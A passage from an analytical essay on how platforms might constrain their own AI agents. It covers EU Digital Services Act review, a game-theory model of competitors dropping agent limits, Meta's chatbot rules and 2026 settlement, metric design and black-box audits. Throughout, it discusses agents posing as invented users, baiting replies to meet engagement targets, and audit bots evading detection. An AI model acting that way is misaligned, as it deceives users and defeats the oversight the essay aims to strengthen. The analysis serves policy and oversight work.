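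The R Street Institute proposes AI raters as the next step. Their votes would count less than human votes, and several models would represent different political viewpoints. They would sort the queue so people see the most promising notes first. Li and colleagues would let AI help human raters check a note, for instance by having two models argue for and against it, but would leave the rating to people.

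The more cautious proposal is better for a platform's own agent. X's writer already filters its drafts with models that predict human ratings. An AI rater trained on the same ratings would tend to approve the drafts those models had selected and would probably make the same mistakes, so it would add approvals without adding much independent judgement. An AI assistant would address a weakness of human raters by opening each link and reporting, for example, that the page never mentions vaccines.

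### Review under the Digital Services Act

European law gives users some protection against hidden interventions, mostly after they happen. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines content moderation to include demoting as well as removing content that is illegal or breaks the platform's own terms, whether software or a person does it.

Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post on either ground must give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the post broke, and whether the platform used automated means. If GardenNet's agent demoted a complaint about the subscription fee as "spam", GardenNet would have to tell the member why, and the member could learn that the post hadn't simply been unpopular.

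Article 20 lets users challenge such a decision for free for at least six months. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Very small companies are generally exempt from the complaints rules.

The Act therefore allows an agent to demote a post without anyone's prior approval, as long as the platform explains the decision and involves a person if the author complains. This takes much less staff time than approving every intervention. If one in a thousand of GardenNet's million daily interventions led to a complaint and each complaint took ten minutes, 28 reviewers could handle them. But the word "supervision" is loose enough that, through automation bias, a member of staff could confirm the software's answers one after another.

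The protection is weakest for the interventions that an engagement target encourages. If the agent demotes a calm answer because arguments draw more replies, Article 17 doesn't clearly apply, because the answer breaks no rule and the company could describe the change as ordinary ranking. The Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems, but the person who wrote the answer still wouldn't learn what happened to it. Promoting an angry post restricts nobody's content directly, so nobody receives a statement of reasons or has an obvious decision to appeal.

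The R Street Institute opposes bringing the Act's approach to the United States, arguing that regulated fact-checking gives officials a way to put pressure on private speech. That objection has less force against Articles 17 and 20, which require a platform to explain and reconsider its own decisions but don't appoint anyone to decide what is true. A company could adopt both duties voluntarily and extend them to ranking changes that its agent makes to meet a target. It could also log promotions for reviewers to sample, since users are unlikely to complain about a promotion.

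## Do the limits survive competition over engagement?

GardenNet could adopt all the controls described so far and still abandon them when a rival's engagement looks higher. In the earlier worked example, an agent fell 54 replies short of its target once the company restricted both personas and promotions. Managers who compare a shortfall like that with a competitor's growth will ask why they should accept it.

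### A model with two platforms

Suppose GardenNet has one competitor, a fictional platform called Allotment, and each must decide whether to keep the limits on its agent. The numbers below are invented annual profits.

| | Allotment keeps its limits | Allotment drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| GardenNet keeps its limits | 100 each | GardenNet 92, Allotment 110 |
| GardenNet drops its limits | GardenNet 110, Allotment 92 | 95 each |

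If Allotment keeps its limits, GardenNet earns 110 by dropping its own and 100 by keeping them. If Allotment drops its limits, GardenNet earns 95 by dropping its own and 92 by keeping them. GardenNet therefore earns more by dropping its limits, whatever Allotment does. Allotment faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both platforms drop their limits and earn 95 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had kept them.

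A penalty can change the result. If q is the chance that someone catches a platform without limits, and F is the fine, the expected penalty is

P = q × F.

When the expected penalty P is above 10, each platform does best by keeping its limits, whatever the other does. When P is below 3, both platforms still drop them. Between 3 and 10, the model predicts that one platform drops its limits and the other keeps them. For example, if P is 5, GardenNet would earn 105 by being the only one to drop its limits, compared with 100 if both kept them. But if Allotment has already dropped its limits, GardenNet would earn 90 by dropping its own and 92 by keeping them. A moderate penalty could therefore leave the platform that keeps its limits with the worst result.

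The fine must also be large enough to offset the chance of not being caught. If a regulator catches one offender in five, F must exceed 50 to raise P above 10. If it catches one in 50, F must exceed 500, which is five years' profit.

The platforms might manage without a regulator, because they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps its limits until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A platform that moves first gains 10 in one year and loses 5 in every later year. If it values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping the limits pays when

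10 ≤ 5 × δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

Most companies are more patient than that. But this arrangement works only if each platform can see what the other's agent is doing, which is hard because invented gardeners look like ordinary members. If GardenNet needs three years to notice them, δ has to be at least 0.87. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's replies may not be that patient. GardenNet could also wrongly suspect Allotment of deception and drop its own limits in response.

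### Users who leave and advertisers who want people

These payoffs leave out how users react when they discover the fake gardeners. If GardenNet thinks there is a 20% chance that members will expose the fakes and leave, and their departure would reduce its payoff by 60, its expected loss is 12, more than the 10 it hoped to gain. The risk of losing users can then deter GardenNet as a fine would.

Users can't always force a platform to change. They got Meta to delete its AI profiles in a day, but they haven't got a block button for its agent on Threads. Leaving a platform also means leaving the friends and groups there. And users who discover a deception on Allotment may start to distrust GardenNet as well, which would hurt GardenNet even though it was honest.

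Advertisers want to reach people who can buy things, so they have a reason to object if a platform counts sock puppets as part of its audience. The platform itself may have the opposite incentive. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies may hesitate to remove automated accounts because more accounts bring in more advertising revenue, though the study didn't measure this. The researchers tested whether eight platforms, including X, Facebook, Reddit and TikTok, would stop a simple bot that logged in through a web browser and posted AI-generated content. None did. The researchers had opened the accounts by hand and avoided posting anything harmful, so the test shows that detection was weak in mid-2024, but not why.

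Even a strict advertiser would probably tolerate an agent that poses as a gardener to keep real gardeners reading. The gardeners see more ads because they stay longer, and an audit would confirm that they are people, which is what the advertiser paid for.

The model also assumes that every limit reduces engagement, but some may reduce it very little. Disclosing a chatbot reduced sales in an old experiment, but in newer ones, labeling arguments as AI-written hardly made them less persuasive. A platform would gain little by removing a label that barely affects engagement. Competition should put more pressure on platforms to drop limits that block highly engaging actions, such as posing as a fellow sufferer or promoting an angry post.

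### Meta's chatbot rules

The best evidence of pressure on a platform's own agents comes from Meta. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behaviour for the company's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Global News, which carried the Reuters report.

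Further evidence came out in January 2026, when internal Meta documents became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. These claims don't all rest on the same kind of evidence:

| Claim | Basis | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules let chatbots flirt with children | The leaked document | Confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages erroneous and removed them |
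| Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded managers for moving too cautiously on AI companions | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | No comment |
| Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned about | Internal documents filed in court | Denied the state's claims |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls for the chatbots | Internal communications, including messages between two employees | Denied the state's claims |
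| Competition drove these decisions | Inference | None |

The two unnamed people also said Zuckerberg was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring, according to RNZ (2025). The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* adds that Meta declined to comment on his instructions. Current and former employees told Reuters that the written rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were "inconsistent with our policies". RNZ reports that Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic roleplay with adults.

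The court documents are stronger evidence than the unnamed sources, but the state chose which ones to file. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that staff warned the companions could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected the parental controls. An employee wrote in one message that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the AI group's leaders had resisted. Stone denied the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

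If these accounts are right, Meta's leadership treated some safety limits as a drawback for the product and overrode staff who wanted more of them. The evidence that competition drove these decisions is weaker. A company without rivals would also want people to spend more time with its chatbots, so an emphasis on engagement doesn't show that Meta feared losing users to another company. The restrictions concerned what chatbots could say and who could use them, and nobody has produced a document in which Meta discusses letting an agent pose as a user.

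A limit can also remain in place but restrain almost nobody. In August 2026, during a federal trial in California, US states questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly when very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, testified that the company was obsessed with increasing user numbers. Meta denied the states' allegations, and the case settled before a verdict.

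### Companies that sell human conversation

Some platforms have a commercial reason to keep participation human. In the registration statement for its 2024 IPO, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years. It presented its archive of conversations as valuable for training language models. If software wrote much of that archive, buyers would be paying for text they could generate themselves.

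The incentive is real but modest, since Reddit expected at least $66.4 million from the contracts in 2024, compared with revenue of $804 million the year before, nearly all from advertising. Data licensing also gives Reddit more reason to control outsiders' bots than its own agents. Reddit can't always tell which comments an outsider's bot wrote, so those comments contaminate the data. But it would know which comments its own agent wrote and could remove them before delivering the data to a buyer, while users went on believing people had written them.

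Digg, a relaunched link-sharing site on which users vote on posts, closed its app in 2026 and blamed bots. A site that ranks posts by votes has little to offer if its users can't trust the votes. A platform whose own agent cast fake votes would run the same risk, since those votes would be just as worthless to readers. But Digg's trouble came from outsiders it failed to keep out, and a young site competing with Reddit could have failed for other reasons. Its closure gives competitors a reason to invest in detecting bots, but not to limit agents whose activity they can switch on and off.

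### Meta's settlement with the states

The trial in California ended on 26 August 2026 with a settlement that forces Meta to accept less engagement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from minors and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. The judge approved the agreement within hours.

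Its terms directly address the problem in the model. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In a public appeal to TikTok and YouTube, Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta gives no figures for this, and it has an interest in restricting its rivals. Still, the states accepted a weaker limit while Meta is the only platform to agree, which suggests they took the competitive disadvantage seriously.

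Some of Meta's payments also depend on its rivals. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, slightly more than the states' figure of up to $17 billion. It says it owes about $12.7 billion regardless, and the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. This gives the two companies little reason to volunteer, since they would have to pay as well as accept the limits. Neither responded when Fortune (2026) asked for comment.

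The guaranteed part is about $1.27 billion a year. NPR reports that Meta made around $16 billion in profit in its latest quarter, so at that rate the settlement would cost about 2% of annual profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". The time limit may matter more to Meta than the payment, because it reduces the hours in which teenagers can see ads.

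Unlike Reddit's licensing contracts, the settlement restrains the platform itself. But the terms that Meta and California published don't mention AI agents. They restrict how long minors use the service and some of what it shows them, but they don't prevent an agent from inviting a reply with a false story. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. The published terms don't specify whether a private chat with one of Meta's own chatbots counts as a direct message. If it does, a chatbot could keep a teenager talking during the night block.

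### Changing the target

A company could weaken the incentive to fake participation by no longer rewarding the agent for this week's replies. It might instead score the agent on whether members say the group was worth their time, or on whether they are still active a year later. Driving members away with fake gardeners would then lower the agent's score.

A large platform has enough users to measure this. Suppose 70% of members normally stay for a year and GardenNet wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each of two groups, one with the agent and one without:

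n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.005² ≈ 134,000.

Waiting a year for results is difficult because the company may replace the agent's model several times in that period. The team would want a faster measure that predicts the slow one, such as visits per week, and the agent would again be optimizing for short-term engagement. Satisfaction scores can also miss deception, since a grieving member comforted by an agent posing as a widow may be very satisfied, and will stay so unless she finds out.

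GardenNet could also exclude the agent's effects from the count. Suppose a thread has 60 comments: 10 by the agent, 20 by members replying to the agent, and 30 by members replying to each other. In similar threads without an agent, members write 25 comments to each other.

| What GardenNet counts | Score |
|---|---|
| All comments | 60 |
| All comments except the agent's | 50 |
| Only comments between members | 30 |
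| Only comments that would probably have appeared without the agent | 25 |

Each exclusion removes a way to inflate the score. Under the count that gives 50, the agent gains nothing by talking to itself. Under the count that gives 30, it also gains nothing by baiting members into answering it. Under the strictest count, which gives 25, it can't raise the score at all. It therefore gets no credit even for an honest question that gets neighbours talking, and an executive paying for the agent will ask what it is for. GardenNet could use the strictest count for its managers' bonuses and judge the agent on something narrower, such as whether members who asked it a question say the answer helped.

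None of this changes how the company makes money. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp argues that when design holds young people's attention, Meta's business model is working as intended, because Meta sells that attention to advertisers. The same criticism applies to giving an agent a new target. As long as advertising revenue depends on the time people spend on the platform, someone in the company will notice the revenue lost under the new target and have a reason to restore the old one.

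### Separating the target from the permission check

The team that gets credit for more replies shouldn't be able to edit the rules that limit them. GardenNet could put a security team in charge of the permission check, deny the growth team any access to the rule file, and not tie any security team member's bonus to engagement. If the growth team wanted to raise the cap on promotions, it would have to ask in writing, and someone with nothing to gain from the change would decide. Banks separate traders from the staff who check their positions for the same reason.

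Meta's case shows how this can fail. Several departments approved the chatbot rules despite the passages about children. According to the court documents, safety staff objected to the companions, and the chief executive overruled them. When two teams report to the same person, they stop being independent once that person takes a side. GardenNet could have the security team report to its board of directors, but that would help less at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

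Assigning the engagement target and the safety rules to different teams has some value even when it fails, because people who disagree leave records. New Mexico could use staff's written arguments to show that they had asked for parental controls. If one team had owned both the target and the rules, there might have been no such record.

### Publishing changes to the rules

A company could also publish every change to its agent's permissions. An entry in GardenNet's log might read: "12 March. Daily cap on promotions raised from 20 to 88. Requested by the growth team. Reason: replies below target." Members and journalists could then object while the change was new. In the model, a log would also let Allotment see that GardenNet was keeping its limits. Neither company can hold the other to an arrangement without a way to check that it is being kept.

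Meta's chatbot rules became public through a leak. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the software developer Simon Willison says he understands why Meta kept the document confidential, but considers such documents some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems will behave. He wants companies to be more open about these decisions. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Markey's office (2025) asked Meta how the document came about, who approved it, and how staff added examples to it, much of which a change log would already have answered.

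A company that has to publish its rules may write vaguer ones, however, or move the important decisions elsewhere. GardenNet could retrain its agent to write more provocative questions without changing any permission, and the log wouldn't record the change unless it also covered new models and new targets. Some details, such as exactly when an alarm goes off, would also help spammers, so the company would have to delay or withhold those entries. Readers can't check a withheld entry, but GardenNet could publish a digital fingerprint of the complete rule file with each update. An auditor could later use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the history, though not that the software had followed the rules.

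### Binding every competitor

A law can remove the advantage that Allotment gets from dropping its limits alone. It might forbid large platforms to run agents under false human identities, with a fine large enough that the expected penalty exceeds 10. Both platforms then keep their limits and earn 100, more than the 95 they would earn without the law. A company that wants to behave well could rationally ask for such a law while refusing to act first. Competitors could try to reach the same result by private agreement, but such agreements can raise antitrust problems.

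The settlement only partly substitutes for legislation, since it binds Meta but is voluntary for the other companies. Engstrom told NPR that some of the settlement's changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

Laws have drawbacks that the model leaves out. A large platform can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new competitor can, so a rule meant to stop a race for engagement could protect the companies already winning it. A badly worded ban could also remove harmless characters, such as the Spanish tutor, and might take years to amend. The European Union exempts smaller services from its heaviest duties, which helps new companies but could let one of them grow quickly with an unrestricted agent. The expected penalty also still depends on q, so a ban that nobody can check adds little to it.

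### Audits and access to data

The EU's Digital Services Act offers two ways to raise that chance for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and kept any commitments it made under codes of conduct. They can demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and ask for explanations. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't.

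An auditor with this access could do what no outsider could: compare the company's list of its agents with the permission check's log, and look for posts that reached the site without passing the check. But the Act has no specific rule against a platform's agent inventing an identity. The closest duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from inauthentic use of the service, and an auditor may take that to mean only outsiders' bots. An audit can also miss an account that the company has recorded as an ordinary user's, unless the auditor samples accounts and traces them to the machines that created them. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so a cautious audit firm may not volunteer to do this.

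Meta's settlement takes a similar approach, giving an auditor broad access to information and the ability to report concerns to the attorneys general. According to Fortune, the auditor checks compliance for five years. Meta says most of the terms last ten years, so for about half that time the states may have to find violations some other way.

Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. A separate provision covers data that is public on the platform, such as post view counts.

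With internal data, researchers could test whether an agent's posts got more recommendations than similar posts by members, or whether complaints about a subscription fee lost reach after a certain date. But they have to know what to ask for, because if a dataset has no field that marks the company's own accounts, a hidden agent looks like any other active gardener. The platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it could plausibly argue that revealing details of a hidden agent would do both. Even access to public data has required enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers that access.

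### Test accounts that pose as users

Researchers can also open accounts and record what the platform shows them, without the company's cooperation. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the accounts, following 14 personas built from census data and a survey of American political types. Each account browsed for about ten minutes, eight times a day, and split its time equally between the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts in reverse chronological order. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

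For each kind of content, the researchers calculated an amplification ratio:

A = (share of the For You feed / share of the Following feed − 1) × 100%.

In a hypothetical example, if toxic posts made up 12% of one feed and 8% of the other, A would be 50%. Across more than 200,000 post views, the For You feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning content. It didn't significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning personas less left-leaning content than the Following feed did.

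The design also tested whether an account's apparent identity mattered apart from its behavior. Within each persona, all 80 accounts followed the same prompt, but three groups of 20 differed from the baseline group in their apparent age, gender or location. On average, these details made little difference to what X showed the accounts. Effects appeared for particular personas about twice as often as chance would predict, but in different directions.

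The For You feed also draws on posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so the ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking. The data are almost two years old and cover an unusual month. Researchers could still apply the method to a platform's labelled agent, for example by calculating A for posts by Grok's account. A high value would suggest that X was giving its own agent extra reach.

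Test accounts couldn't expose an unlabelled agent, because they show a post and its author's name but not who controls the author. Researchers would record an agent posing as a gardener as a real gardener. They also couldn't tell whether an agent or the usual ranking formula had moved a post down the feed. A platform that recognised the test accounts could show them a cleaner feed than everyone else gets. Morosini and colleagues tried to avoid detection by adding human-like pauses, opening the accounts gradually and routing each through an internet address in its supposed location.

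These are a bot operator's techniques, and the audit was itself inauthentic participation as defined here. One team ran 1,120 accounts that appeared to be separate users, and people whose posts those accounts liked would have thought that strangers appreciated them. If the agents followed a prompt encouraging them to act on at least one post in five, they took some 40,000 actions, though some of these only opened replies. The researchers' ethics board gave them an exemption, and they checked with a law clinic that the project was legal. Their agents never posted anything, so the deception was far milder than the University of Zurich's on Reddit, which included an invented trauma counsellor.

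Auditors could do less harm by using accounts that only scroll, but the test would be less realistic because the algorithm would have less behaviour to respond to. A platform could instead supply test accounts whose likes don't count, but it would then know which accounts the auditors were using.
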